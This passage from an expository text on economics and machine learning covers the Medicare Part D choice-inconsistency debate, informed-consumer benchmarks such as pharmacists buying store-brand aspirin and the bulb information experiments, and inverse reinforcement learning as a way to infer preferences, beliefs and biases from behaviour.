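Abaluck and Gruber (2009), in *Choice Inconsistencies Among the Elderly*, an earlier version of the study, call their method an "adjusted" revealed preference approach. It takes some weights from people's choices and imposes others in advance. The premium weight stays as estimated and serves as the value of a dollar. Drug payments get the same weight, printed features get none, and risk and quality keep their estimated weights. Dividing by the premium weight expresses each plan's value as a cost in dollars:

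$$C_{ij} = \pi_j + \mu^{*}_{ij} + \frac{\beta_2}{\beta_0}\sigma^2_{ij} + \frac{\delta}{\beta_0}q_{b(j)}$$

Since β₀ is negative and people like quality, the last term lowers the adjusted cost of a high-quality plan. A person's loss is the adjusted cost of the plan she chose minus the lowest adjusted cost available to her. If the plans have equal risk and quality, someone who picks plan B loses $200.

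The average loss across the sample was about 27% of total costs. This was below the 30.9% people could have saved by minimising cost alone, because the cheapest plans had slightly lower quality ratings.

Since risk and quality change the answer so little, the 27% depends mostly on the decision about what should count. The fivefold gap in weights helps explain why people overspent, but the formula would give about the same loss if they had chosen expensive plans for some other reason. The gap does affect the dollar value of quality. If the drug-payment weight were taken as the true value of a dollar, each point of quality would be worth more than five times as much.

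The 2009 version also estimates that limiting people to the three plans with the lowest average cost would probably have made them better off, but that offering them a random selection of plans would not. Both estimates assume that insurers' prices would stay the same, although insurers might charge more if they faced less competition.

### Passing the axioms

Ketcham, Kuminoff and Powers (2016) challenged these conclusions in a comment published under the same title, *Choice Inconsistencies among the Elderly*. They used Medicare's own records, which are more complete than the pharmacy data, and corrected one striking result. In the original study, about 10% of people bought donut-hole coverage, whether they spent a little on drugs or a lot. In Medicare's records, the share rises with spending, so people did take some account of their own needs.

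In their 2016 reply, also titled *Choice Inconsistencies among the Elderly*, Abaluck and Gruber concede that their graph overstated the case. But they find in the same records that 14.6% of people would have saved money with donut-hole coverage, and only 22% of those people bought it. The other 78% lost an average of $590.

The comment's main finding is that 79% of decisions from 2006 to 2010 satisfied basic axioms of consumer theory, assuming full information. A choice passes this test if some preference that favours lower cost, less risk and higher quality could have produced it, so the test is the dominance test described earlier with more attributes.

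Ketcham, Kuminoff and Powers (2016) explain why they prefer it in *Rejoinder to Abaluck and Gruber*. They argue that the 2011 study tested whether people maximised one particular utility function chosen by the researchers. If that function is wrong, sensible choices will look like mistakes.

But each attribute added to a dominance test makes the test easier to pass. As Abaluck and Gruber point out, a plan that costs thousands of dollars more can't fail if its quality rating is slightly higher. If brand counts as an attribute, choosing the wrong company never counts as a mistake. Our buyer could pick plan B every year and always pass, as long as a different company sells plan A.

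In 2006, among people whose menu included a plan that was dominated on cost and risk by another plan of the same brand, 38% picked a dominated plan. If they had chosen at random, 46% would have. Since more than half of random choosers would avoid a dominated plan, this test can't show that most people choose well. It is much better at showing that those who fail have made a mistake, and 38% is a high failure rate when a brand typically offers only two or three plans.

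Ketcham and colleagues also calculated how much people would need to value something unrecorded, such as a trusted company, for their choices to make sense. The median was $47. Abaluck and Gruber object that this compares the chosen plan with the wrong alternative. Suppose a buyer picks a plan when a second plan costs $10 less with slightly less risk, and a third costs $300 less with the same risk. The $47 figure comes from comparisons like the one with the second plan, where $10 is enough to explain her choice. But she also turned down the third plan, and for that to make sense, she must value something about her own plan at least $300 more than what the third offers.

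Ketcham and colleagues reply with an example in which Abaluck and Gruber's method gives $50 but the buyer needs to value the unrecorded quality at only $34. The $34 comes from comparing her plan with the best of the others. In the same example, she needs to value quality at $61 to justify rejecting the cheapest plan, so $50 is still a valid lower bound for that comparison. The larger figure is more relevant here because a choice makes sense only if it beats every alternative. Its median is $166 by Abaluck and Gruber's calculation and $138 by Ketcham and colleagues'. Neither calculation shows whether people value a trusted company that much.

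### Did people learn?

By 2010, the share of people choosing a plan dominated within its own brand had fallen from 38% to 23%. Some of this decline may reflect learning, but the share doesn't measure how much money people lose by choosing these plans. If 38% of people lose $50 each, the average loss across everyone is $19. If 23% lose $120 each, the average is almost $28. The menu also changes each year, so people may avoid dominated plans only because insurers offer fewer of them.

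Abaluck and Gruber studied the change directly in a companion paper, *Evolving Choice Inconsistencies* (2016). They report that people missed out on more savings over time, mainly because the plans insurers offered changed, and that people did not get better at choosing from a given menu. These results are consistent with the falling share of dominated choices, so the two teams don't contradict each other on the facts. Comparing choices from a fixed menu is the better test of learning, although it depends on Abaluck and Gruber's view of which plan is best.

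### Predicting choices in other regions

Ketcham and colleagues also tested whether the supposed biases help predict behaviour. They estimated two models in one part of the country and used them to predict choices elsewhere. One was Abaluck and Gruber's model, and the other was a version without biases, in which people weigh premiums and drug payments equally and ignore printed features except for their effect on cost and risk.

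Ketcham and colleagues report that the model without biases did better on most of their measures, including the share of people with donut-hole coverage, the share choosing dominated plans and median spending. Abaluck and Gruber answer that totals like these don't show who chose which plan. When they predicted each plan's market share instead, their model with biases was off by 12.0 percentage points on average, compared with 12.9 for the model without them. It also gave a higher probability to the plans people actually chose, 8.0% compared with 4.5%. Ketcham and colleagues couldn't reproduce this advantage with their own cost calculator. In their results, the model without biases correctly predicted the plan for 14.4% of people, and the model with biases did so for 12.3%.

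So which model does better depends on the measure and on how the researchers calculate costs, and neither predicts individual choices well. Even a clear win for one model might not have settled much. Abaluck and Gruber note that the version without biases also predicts a realistic amount of overspending, because the random shock accounts for more of each choice in that version. A model can therefore predict overspending correctly without showing whether people had a good reason for it.

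The regional estimates make it hard to put a single number on the bias. Ketcham and colleagues found that the premium weight was 1.1 times the drug-payment weight in the region around Minnesota and 12.3 times in the region around Massachusetts. It is hard to believe that people in Minnesota make almost no mistake of this kind while people in Massachusetts make an enormous one. In Abaluck and Gruber's own regional estimates, the ratio runs from about 2 to 31. Still, they find that the premium weight is larger than the drug-payment weight in all 31 regions they estimated, which is good evidence for the direction of the bias, though not for its size.

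In another check, Ketcham and colleagues added the characters in each plan's encrypted identification code as variables, which should not matter to a buyer. Several appeared to affect choices. In Abaluck and Gruber's version of the check, one extra "x" in the code made a plan $71 less attractive. Abaluck and Gruber suggest that the codes may reflect something real, such as which plans applied to Medicare first. If so, the printed features might also reflect something real, and a weight on them would be weaker evidence of a mistake than it first appeared.

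### Who owns the unexplained part

Most of the remaining disagreement concerns the shock ε and the general popularity of certain brands. The 2011 estimate gives neither any value, so if someone pays more for a plan because of something the researchers didn't record, the whole extra cost counts as a loss.

In the two-plan example, the average loss depends heavily on how the shock is interpreted. Under the estimated weights, 66% of buyers choose plan B. If the shock doesn't affect their welfare, all of them lose $200, and the average loss across all buyers is $132. If the shock reflects real tastes, about 26% of buyers like plan B enough to justify the extra $200 and would still choose it with corrected weights, so only 40% make a mistake. Many of that 40% also get something they like from plan B, which offsets part of the $200. The average loss falls to about $66, even though buyers' choices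 and the estimated weights are the same.

Abaluck and Gruber recalculated their estimate in this way with Medicare's records:

| Brand popularity reflects real value | Shock reflects real value | Average loss, share of costs |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 19.6% |
| No | Yes | 16.4% |
| Yes | No | 24.3% |
| Yes | Yes | 9.4% |

Counting brand as a taste raises the estimated loss to 24.3%, because if a popular brand is worth more, everyone who chose a less popular one has made a new mistake. This is surprising, since counting one more taste should make people's choices look better. Once the shock also counts, choices of less popular brands can reflect individual taste, and the loss falls to 9.4%, or $134 a person.

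Ketcham and colleagues conclude that about two thirds of the loss reported in 2011 comes from treating everything unobserved as a mistake. They say a researcher could defend that treatment only by knowing everything about a plan that matters to the people choosing it. This is a serious objection to the 27% figure, because people may well value a company that answers the phone or doesn't argue about claims, and customer ratings capture these things only roughly.

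Abaluck and Gruber looked for several of the missing attributes. They left out people who ordered drugs by mail, added a measure of how many pharmacies accept each plan, and allowed for drugs that need the insurer's approval in advance. None of these changes affected the loss much. They think many people choose a familiar brand because they can't work out the costs, in which case its popularity doesn't show that it serves them better. That is plausible, but these checks don't rule out other good reasons for people's choices.

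An unrecorded attraction is a weaker explanation for the gap between the two weights. An equal-weights model could reproduce the 66% share for plan B if the average buyer valued some hidden feature of it at $326. But buyers take different drugs, so the difference in cost between the two plans varies from buyer to buyer. If they all like the hidden feature and also give full weight to their drug payments, those who would pay much more under plan B should avoid it far more often. Abaluck and Gruber estimate the drug-payment weight from these differences between buyers, and the response is weak. Good service at one company can't easily explain that. Errors in the cost calculations could, but only if they were large. The case that people underweight drug payments is therefore much stronger than the case for a 27% loss.

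In *Evaluating Consumers' Choices of Medicare Part D Plans*, Keane, Ketcham and colleagues later tried to split the shock into hidden preferences and errors. They use a mixture-of-experts model, which lets people differ in how they choose as well as in what they prefer, and they find that average losses from poor choices are small. Splitting the shock is more realistic than treating it as all taste or all mistake, but the split still depends on assumptions about which choices reveal what people want.

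Abaluck and Gruber suggest looking for evidence outside the purchase records. Researchers could tell people which plan is cheapest for them and see whether they switch, although in an experiment that sent people personalised plan costs, fewer switched than the 2011 model would suggest. Researchers could also ask people who ended up in a cheaper plan after their expensive one closed whether they miss the old plan or are glad of the money.

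## Using better-informed choices to correct the rest

Premiums and pharmacy bills are both money, so economists had a reason to insist that buyers of drug plans should weigh them equally. Most attributes have no such rule. Economists can't work out from theory how much a familiar name on a bottle of aspirin should be worth to a buyer, or how much a buyer should mind a light bulb that is slow to warm up.

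An observer can still correct some estimates of people's preferences by finding others who face the same choice under better conditions. These others may know more about the goods, have just been told the relevant facts, or see a price tag that includes a cost shops usually leave off. If they want the same things as everyone else but choose differently, the difference measures everyone else's mistake. Economists have used this benchmark to study painkillers, light bulbs, drug plans and sales taxes.

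### What pharmacists buy

In 2013 the US pharmacy chain CVS sold 100 tablets of Bayer aspirin online for $6.29 and 100 of its own brand for $1.99. Both had the same dosage, directions and active ingredient. A shopper who pays the extra $4.30 may be wasting it, or she may be paying for more reliable manufacturing or the comfort of a familiar name. In *Do Pharmacists Buy Bayer?*, Bronnenberg, Dubé and colleagues (2015) looked at what people who know about medicines buy for themselves, rather than deciding in advance what the name is worth.

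The data came from US households that scanned the barcodes of their shopping between 2004 and 2011. In surveys, people from the same households gave their occupations and tried to pick the active ingredients of five well-known headache remedies from a list. The average respondent got 59% right and pharmacists got 89%.

Store brands made up 74% of the headache pills that the average household bought, and 91% of those bought by pharmacists' households. The other 9% may not reflect a pharmacist's judgment, since shops run out of store brands and other members of the household buy pills too. In the few households where both the main shopper and a second shopper were pharmacists, national brands made up 1.6% of purchases.

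Store brands made up nearly 85% of purchases by shoppers who could name all five ingredients, against just over 60% for those who could name none. But people keen to save money may both buy store brands and read labels. Occupation is a better test, because a wish to save money on aspirin is unlikely to lead someone to become a pharmacist. Bronnenberg and colleagues compared purchases in the same chain, region and quarter by households with similar incomes and demographics. The store-brand share was 15 percentage points higher when the main shopper was a pharmacist or physician, and 8 points higher when the main shopper had another health care job.

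Health workers were no more likely than other people to buy store-brand salt, sugar and baking soda, so they don't seem to be unusually thrifty in general. Chefs bought store brands for 77% of these staples, compared with 60% for the average household, and the gap was still 12 points after similar adjustments. For most other food and drink, chefs bought nearly as many national brands as everyone else. By this benchmark, most people who pay extra for a brand of cereal like it better, while many who pay extra for a brand of aspirin are making a mistake.

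The benchmark still leaves some value in the brand of aspirin. Bronnenberg and colleagues modeled what would happen if everyone chose headache remedies as pharmacists and physicians do. At current prices, people would spend 13.5% less, but they would be better off by only 3.8% of what they spend now. In the model, the difference is the value of the brands they would give up. The fall in spending comes fairly directly from the purchase data, but the 3.8% depends on strong assumptions about how tastes vary, and the researchers offer it as an illustration.

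### Telling people what things cost

When there are no experts to copy, researchers can inform ordinary people and see whether their choices change. Allcott and Taubinsky (2015), in *Evaluating Behaviorally Motivated Policy*, did this with compact fluorescent bulbs, the main energy-saving bulbs before LEDs. Compact fluorescents used about a quarter of the electricity of traditional incandescent bulbs and lasted about eight times as long.

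They gave 1,533 Americans $10 each to spend online on either one fluorescent bulb or a pack of four incandescents. Each person chose at 15 different pairs of prices. Someone who took the fluorescent at equal prices, but the incandescents when they were a dollar cheaper, valued the fluorescent at about 50 cents more. The treatment group then learned that eight years of light would cost $56 with incandescents and $16 with a fluorescent, counting both bulbs and electricity. The control group read about bulb sales and the number of bulbs in American buildings. Everyone then chose at 15 pairs of prices again, and the experimenters carried out one choice at random, so any of them could cost real money. (A small group skipped the first round, to check that people weren't just repeating their earlier answers.)

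The information made people value the fluorescent $2.30 more on average. At equal prices, 77% of the treatment group chose it, 12 percentage points more than in the control group. The other 23% still wanted incandescents after learning that those bulbs would cost $40 more to use, so they probably disliked something about the fluorescent.

Allcott and Taubinsky also ran an experiment in the shops of a large home improvement retailer, where they randomly varied both information and discounts. The information had no statistically detectable effect, and they put the upper limit at around 5 percentage points. Shoppers in the control group could get some of the same information in the shop, and a busy aisle may have weakened the message for shoppers in the treatment group.

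The experiment with personalised drug-plan costs, mentioned in the Medicare dispute, used the same approach. In *Comparison Friction*, Kling, Mullainathan and colleagues studied 406 older patients of the University of Wisconsin hospital system. About half received a letter with the predicted cost of their current plan for the coming year, the name and cost of the cheapest plan for their drugs, how much they would save by changing plans, and the deadline for switching. A printout listed the costs of all the other plans. The comparison group received a letter with the address of the Medicare website, where anyone could get the same figures free.

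Of the people who received personalised costs, 28% switched plans, compared with 17% of the comparison group. The letters reduced predicted costs by an average of about $100 a year, or roughly 5%, counting those who didn't switch. Moving everyone to the cheapest plan would have saved an average of $533.

Kling and colleagues think people hadn't looked up the figures because they expected to save little. They asked members of the comparison group how much they could have saved with the cheapest plan. Of those who could give an estimate, more than 70% guessed too low, and the average underestimate was over $400. Someone who expects to save $50 can sensibly decide not to compare plans, even if she would have saved $500.

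### Putting a price on the mistake

American shops usually post prices without sales tax and add the tax at the till. In work published in 2009, Raj Chetty, Adam Looney and Kory Kroft tested whether shoppers take the tax into account. They labelled supermarket products with prices that included tax, and compared the effect on sales with the effect of an ordinary price change. In a second study, they compared how demand for alcohol responds to taxes and to prices. According to Allcott and Taubinsky, people were 35% as attentive to sales taxes as to product prices in the first study, and 6% as attentive in the second.

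Suppose a shop sells something for $10 plus 80 cents tax. Shoppers who are 35% attentive to the tax will act as though it were 28 cents. A label that makes them account for all 80 cents should reduce sales as much as a 52-cent price rise would, so the size of their mistake is 52 cents.

The same reasoning works for any mistake that information can remove. If full information changes demand as much as a price change of d dollars would, then d measures the average mistake among people at the margin, meaning those so close to indifferent that a small price change would switch them. In terms of market shares:

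$$d = \frac{\text{change in share from full information}}{\text{change in share from a one-dollar price change}}$$

The price change in the denominator is one that informed people face. Allcott and Taubinsky call d the equivalent price metric.

For example, suppose a shop sells an efficient bulb and an ordinary bulb at the same price, and 50 of its 100 customers buy the efficient one. Once they all know the running costs, 70 do. Taking a dollar off the efficient bulb then attracts another 10. The information added 20 buyers and the dollar added 10, so d is 20 divided by 10, or $2. If every customer undervalues the efficient bulb by $2, an observer can add $2 to what each customer seems willing to pay for it and get the choices they would make with full information.

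### One average, different mistakes

The same figures could come from a shop where most customers make no mistake. Suppose 80 of the 100 already know the running costs. Fifty of them buy the efficient bulb, and the other 30 prefer the ordinary one for its light, by amounts spread evenly between $0 and $3. The remaining 20 don't know the costs. If they did, they would prefer the efficient bulb by $1, but they underestimate its savings by $4, so they act as though they preferred the ordinary bulb by $3.

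Full information wins over those 20, and the share rises from 50 to 70 as before. A dollar off then attracts 10 of the 30 who like the ordinary light, so d is again $2. But if an adviser adds $2 to everyone's apparent value for the efficient bulb and picks a bulb for each customer, 40 people get the wrong one:

| Customers | Apparent extra value of the efficient bulb | True extra value | Bulb after adding $2 |
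|---|---|---|---|
| 50 informed | Above $0 | The same | Efficient (right) |
| 20 informed | −$2 to $0 | The same | Efficient (wrong) |
| 10 informed | −$3 to −$2 | The same | Ordinary (right) |
| 20 mistaken | −$3 | $1 | Ordinary (wrong) |

Twenty people who had chosen well lose an average of $1 each, and the 20 who needed help get none. A $2 subsidy would also move the 20 who had chosen well, but it would at least pay them for switching.

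The formula fails here because the people at the margin are not the ones making the mistake. Allcott and Taubinsky show that d can also be too low. If information made many people switch in each direction but left every market share unchanged, d would be zero even though many people had been making mistakes.

They avoided this problem online by recording what each person would pay before and after receiving the information. The information raised the fluorescent's share by 12 percentage points at equal prices and by 7 points when the fluorescent was a dollar cheaper. Since a dollar's difference in price changed the choices of about 10% of informed people, the formula gives a d of about $0.94 over this range. But participants whose initial valuations fell within the range raised those valuations by an average of $2.11, so the formula underestimated the mistake by more than half.

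Even $2.11 is only an average, so adding it to everyone's valuation would overcorrect some people and undercorrect others. In the treatment group as a whole, only 36% of people raised their valuations by between $1 and $10.

This matters for policy because a ban on incandescents also affects people who have good reasons to buy them. Allcott and Taubinsky calculate that a subsidy of about $3 for the fluorescent would be best if inattention and lack of information were the only problems. A ban would do more harm than good, since many informed people would still pay considerably more for incandescents. The calculation leaves out pollution. J-PAL, a research centre that specialises in randomised trials, concludes in its summary that subsidies combined with information may do more good than a ban.

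The problem also affects the studies of drug plans and fuel economy described earlier, which compare how people respond to two kinds of cost. Allcott and Taubinsky show that this comparison gives the average mistake at the margin only under stricter conditions than d requires. For example, the fivefold gap between the weights on premiums and drug payments may arise because some buyers weigh the two equally and others ignore drug payments. Multiplying everyone's drug-payment weight by five would then be wrong for both groups.

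### Do experts want the same things?

The painkiller study assumes that informed and uninformed shoppers would benefit equally from a brand. WJCT (2013), a public radio station, broadcast some buyers' reasons for choosing brands. One man didn't want his wife to think he was cheap, a woman said Bayer reminded her of her grandmother, and a lawyer thought a couple of dollars was a fair price for not having to work out the difference. A pharmacist's purchases may be evidence of what the lawyer would have found if he had compared the products, but they aren't evidence that the woman was wrong to pay for a brand that reminded her of her grandmother.

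Bronnenberg and colleagues checked several other ways experts might differ. Richer people tend to buy more national brands, so the main comparisons hold income constant. Lawyers are highly educated and well paid, but they buy fewer store-brand painkillers than pharmacists, physicians or nurses. Free samples and staff discounts don't explain the gap, because it was still 14 percentage points among shoppers who were not currently employed. Health workers and other people also made similar choices about recorded attributes, such as the active ingredient and the form of the pill.

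The most informative check was limited to shoppers who knew all five active ingredients and fully agreed that store brands are just as safe. Among them, the gap between pharmacists or physicians and other people fell from 15 points to 3, and the remaining gap could easily be chance. If pharmacists bought more store brands because they had unusual tastes, they should also have bought more than equally informed people. The check is slightly weaker than it looks, because anyone who trusts store brands completely is likely to buy them, whatever the reason for that trust.

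The researchers also argue that any remaining difference in tastes would make them underestimate the mistake, since doctors probably care more than most people about the quality of medicine. This argument is reasonable for quality, but it doesn't cover sentimental attachment to a brand.

They acknowledge that painkillers pose a harder problem, because a woman who believes Bayer works better may get more headache relief from it through the placebo effect. The attribute mapping itself would then depend on her belief. Her extra $4.30 would buy relief that a sceptical pharmacist couldn't get from the same tablets, and correcting her belief would take that relief away.

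### Information that persuades

Informed choices are a good benchmark only if the information removes mistakes and has no other effect. Allcott and Taubinsky call such a treatment a "pure nudge", and regard the assumption that theirs is one as perhaps the greatest weakness of their approach. Someone who has just read about the savings from a fluorescent bulb may guess that the experimenters want her to buy it, and do so to please them.

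To test for this, they showed half of the treatment group a second screen, which said that the fluorescent bulb takes longer to warm up and contains mercury, so people should recycle it rather than throw it away. People who read this had less reason to think the experimenters were promoting the bulb, but the treatment's effect on them was statistically indistinguishable from its effect on those who read only about the savings. Pressure to please the experimenters therefore probably didn't account for much of the $2.30.

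The drug-plan letters are more open to this objection. They singled out one plan, stated what the reader would gain from it and gave a deadline, and they came from a study run with a hospital that the patients trusted. Among people who received the letters, 9% switched to the cheapest plan, compared with 2% in the comparison group. The shares who switched to some other plan were 20% and 15%, a difference that could be due to chance. Some people may have just followed what looked like a recommendation. Kling and colleagues say that further research would be needed to separate the effects of the letter's features.

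People who followed the letter don't seem to have regretted it. The following year, 20% of those who had received it switched plans again, versus 23% of the comparison group, and the two groups were about equally satisfied. The sample was too small to rule out a slight loss of quality.

In a later survey, Kling and colleagues asked people to compare their own plan with the cheapest one without telling them which was which. The survey showed each plan's cost for that person's drugs, its enrollment and its Medicare quality ratings. In the comparison group, 63% of those who had not chosen the cheapest plan did not pick their own. Because this survey had no recommended plan or deadline, the result supports the view that many of the original choices were mistakes. But with the names hidden, people could not take into account their trust in a company. Some critics argue more broadly that no way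 of presenting a choice is neutral.

### When information doesn't sink in

Allcott and Taubinsky ended the screen about savings with a question, whose answer was $40, to check that people had taken in the figures. On the first attempt, 64% of people typed the right number. Those who were still wrong after a second try were shown the answer, but 11% of the group never typed it. Leaving these people out raised the estimated effect by only 4%, so failure to understand the screen had little influence on the result.

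A person may also understand the total and still give it too little weight. People pay for electricity in many small amounts, which can be easy to neglect, and showing them the sum on a screen may not fix this. Any remaining neglect will look like a preference for incandescents. If information corrects only part of a mistake, the benchmark will understate the size of the mistake.

The drug-plan experiment has a larger gap of this kind, since 72% of the people who received personalised costs kept their plans. Some may have thought the savings weren't worth the trouble of switching. Kling and colleagues doubt that this trouble could cancel the benefits for those who switched. The letters caused only about 10% of recipients to switch, so an average saving of $103 across the whole group implies about $1,030 for each person who switched because of the letter. Switching also took only one phone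 call. That argument doesn't apply to the people who stayed, who may have ignored the letter, dreaded learning a new company's procedures or liked the insurer they had.

There is some evidence for the last explanation. Kling and colleagues had expected the letters to work best on customers of the most popular insurers, who might have picked a well-known name because they knew little about the costs. But the letters saved these customers only about $28 on average, compared with $265 for customers of smaller insurers. The researchers conclude that popular insurers may attract people who care more about a trusted company than about price. They may also attract people who don't read letters about drug plans, and the experiment can't be used to distinguish between these explanations.

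## Inferring weights, beliefs and biases from actions

Economists could compare ordinary shoppers with pharmacists, but a route planner or a household robot that has to learn what one person wants often has only a record of what she did. Machine-learning researchers call this task inverse reinforcement learning, which means inferring an agent's reward function from its actions. A reward function gives every situation a number, which is higher for better situations. The task is the inverse of ordinary reinforcement learning, in which a programmer writes the reward function and a machine searches for actions that earn as much reward as possible.

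Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell gave the problem its first formal statement in 2000, according to Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. A common version makes the reward a weighted sum:

$$R(s) = w \cdot f(s) = \sum_k w_k f_k(s)$$

Here s is a state (the person's situation at one step), f(s) lists the features of that state, and w lists the weights on those features. This is the value V from the logit model under another name, and if the features are the attributes she cares about, w holds her attribute weights. The main difference is that actions come in sequences. An early step may make sense only because of a later one, so the observer also has to work out what she could have been planning.

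### One commute

Suppose a woman drives to work. At the first junction she can take local streets, or a ring road that reaches a river after 10 minutes. At the river she can cross a toll bridge or drive round. One morning she takes the ring road and the bridge, and an observer wants to know how much she minds paying the toll.

The features are minutes and dollars. The observer fixes the weight on a minute at −1 and considers two possible weights on a dollar, −1 and −4.

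| Route | Minutes | Toll | Total cost if a dollar is as bad as 1 minute | Total cost if a dollar is as bad as 4 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local streets | 20 | $0 | 20 | 20 |
| Ring road and bridge | 15 | $3 | 18 | 27 |
| Ring road and way round | 24 | $0 | 24 | 24 |

The observer also needs a choice model. The most popular one is Boltzmann rationality, which applies the logit formula at every step:

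$$P(a \mid s) \propto e^{\beta Q(s,a)}$$

Q(s,a) is the reward from taking action a in state s plus the most she can earn afterwards. Like the logit's μ, β controls how reliably she takes the better action. Here β is 0.25.

If a dollar is as bad as one minute, the best total is 18 by the ring road and 20 by local streets, so she takes the ring road with a probability of 62%. At the river, the total is 8 for the bridge and 14 for the way round, so she crosses with a probability of 82%. The probability of both actions is 51%. If a dollar is as bad as four minutes, the same calculation gives 27% for the ring road and 32% for the bridge, or 8.6% for both.

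Starting from even odds, the observer applies Bayes's rule and gets a probability of 0.51 / (0.51 + 0.086), or 86%, that she barely minds the toll. If she takes the same route the next morning, the probability rises to 97%. Real problems have far more states and candidate weights, and the observer has to solve the planning problem again for each candidate.

Some reward functions are impossible to tell apart. Suppose another one adds 50 points for reaching the river and takes away 50 for leaving it. Every route past the river includes both, so her choices would be the same. The ambiguity is worse if the observer assumes she always acts optimally, because a reward of zero everywhere makes every action optimal and so fits anything she does. Skalse and Abate note that Ng and Russell acknowledged this kind of ambiguity in 2000.

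### Copying what someone does

In 2004 Pieter Abbeel and Ng found a use for inverse reinforcement learning that avoids much of the ambiguity. In apprenticeship learning, as *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) describes it, the task is to infer a reward function that is good enough for finding behaviour that matches a person's. The mathematics is short. If reward is a weighted sum of features, the expected reward from behaving in a certain way, π, is:

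$$V(\pi) = w \cdot \bar f(\pi), \qquad \bar f(\pi) = E\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t f(s_t)\Big]$$

The list f̄ holds the average total of each feature over all steps, with a factor γ, slightly below 1, that makes later steps count less. A machine that matches the person's averages gets the same average reward as she does, whatever w is.

Suppose the commuter takes the bridge three days a week and local streets on the other two, averaging 17 minutes and $1.80. A self-driving car with the same averages serves her as well as her own driving did, and nobody has to find out how much she minds the toll. But we can't tell from the averages whether she would still cross if the toll rose to $10. Matching a person's features also reproduces her mistakes, so if she takes the bridge because she doesn't know about the toll, the car will keep paying it for her.

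This is fine if the aim is to make a machine drive like an expert. Skalse and Abate distinguish that aim from finding out what a person wants, which requires the inferred reward to be the true one.

### Adding beliefs to the inference

The observer assumed that the commuter knew about the toll. Suppose instead that cameras record number plates and the bill comes by post at the end of the month, so the observer allows a 20% chance that the commuter thinks the bridge is free. If she thinks so, she would take her route with a probability of 70%, however much she minds paying. After one morning, the observer's probability that she barely minds the toll is 72% instead of 86%.

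More data make the difference larger. After she takes the same route on ten mornings, the observer who assumes she knows about the toll is practically certain that she barely minds it, while the observer who allows for a false belief puts the probability at 54%. A belief that the bridge is free best explains her consistency, and if she believes that, her route is no evidence of how much she minds paying.

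In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016) developed a method to jointly infer preferences, beliefs and one bias, time inconsistency, which is the tendency to make plans and later abandon them. They model it with hyperbolic discounting, which divides the value of an outcome by 1 + kd, where d is the delay and k measures impatience. If k is 1 per day, a person prefers $100 now to $110 tomorrow, because the $110 is discounted to $55. But she prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, because their discounted values are $3.44 and $3.23. When the thirtieth day arrives, she changes her mind and takes the $100.

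The probability that she takes action a follows the same formula as before, with a noise parameter α in place of β and the following expected utility in place of Q:

$$EU_{s,d}[a] = \frac{1}{1+kd}\,U(s,a) + E\big[EU_{s',d+1}[a']\big]$$

The first term is the discounted utility of the action, and the second is the utility she expects from the next state s′ and her next action a′. The second term depends heavily on how she forecasts a′. A naive planner expects her future self to weigh things as she does now, while a sophisticated planner knows that her future self will be just as impatient about the choices she faces then. The planner's beliefs are probabilities for each possible state of the world, such as a shop being open, and she averages over those states.

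A person is then a combination of five things: her beliefs p, her utilities U, her type Y (consistent, naive or sophisticated), her impatience k and her noise α. Given a sequence of actions:

$$P(p, U, Y, k, \alpha \mid \text{actions}) \propto P(\text{actions} \mid p, U, Y, k, \alpha)\,P(p, U, Y, k, \alpha)$$

Evans and colleagues start by treating all values within set limits as equally likely. A computer then calculates how probable the actions would be under each combination in a grid of values, and keeps the whole resulting distribution rather than only the best fit.

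### Two walks to lunch

In the main example, Alice sets off for lunch and ends up eating at D2, a donut store on the shortest path to the Vegetarian Cafe. D1, another branch of the same chain, was closer to where she started. A standard model can explain this only as noise, because she should have gone to D1 if she wanted a donut and kept walking if she wanted the cafe.

In an invented example, a naive planner gains 10 units of utility when she eats a donut and loses 8 one step later. Lunch at the cafe gives her 8, and k is 1. D1 is four steps away, D2 five and the cafe eight. At the start, the cafe is worth 8/9, or 0.89, and D1 is worth 10/5 − 8/6, or 0.67, so she heads for the cafe. At the door of D2, the donut is worth 10 − 8/2, or 6, and the cafe, now three steps away, is worth 8/4, or 2, so she goes in for the donut.

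With the other numbers unchanged, any value for the cafe between 6 and 24 would produce the same walk. The observer can infer that Alice likes the cafe more than the donut, but not overwhelmingly more, which is nearly the opposite of what one would guess from her lunch.

Beth has the same preferences but is sophisticated. She knows what would happen at D2, so she takes a longer route of ten steps and reaches the cafe. At the start, that is worth 8/11 (0.73) to her, which is still better than D1.

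If Beth's route also leads towards a noodle shop that is closed, she may have wanted noodles, found the shop shut and settled for the cafe. Joint inference keeps this explanation alongside the earlier one, and links what she likes to what she believed. Her walk is good evidence that she likes noodles if she was sure the shop was open, but no evidence either way if she knew it was closed. She may also have been wandering. A helpful assistant would tell Beth when the noodle shop opens if she likes noodles, but keep her away from donuts if the earlier explanation is right.

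Evans and colleagues compared the program's inferences with those of people. In the first experiment, 120 subjects had already seen the walker go to the cafe twice and knew she had accurate information. They rated giving in to temptation the most plausible explanation of Alice's walk, and avoiding temptation the most plausible explanation of Beth's. In the second experiment, 71 subjects saw only one of the two walks, without that background, and wrote their own explanations. The program and the subjects had the same three leading explanations for each walk. Both favoured false beliefs and simple preferences (such as liking D2 better than D1) over time inconsistency, which fits the walks only for a narrow range of utilities.

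In the third experiment, 50 subjects saw the same person choose donuts twice and the cafe once. The program gave a 59% probability that she preferred the cafe, and 54% of the subjects thought she did. The margin of error was 7 points, so this may not be a majority. Still, if people simply counted choices, we would expect nearly all of them to think she preferred donuts.

The walkers were fictional, so agreement with human judges can't show that the program found anyone's true preferences. Evans and colleagues say researchers need another standard for evaluating such programs.

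### Do people infer preferences this way?

*Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025) describes everyday social life as a form of inverse reinforcement learning, in which people infer each other's goals from what they do and say. An older view in psychology is that people rely on cues, such as how many attractive things the chosen option contained. Jern, Lucas and Kemp tested the two accounts against each other in *People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making* (2017).

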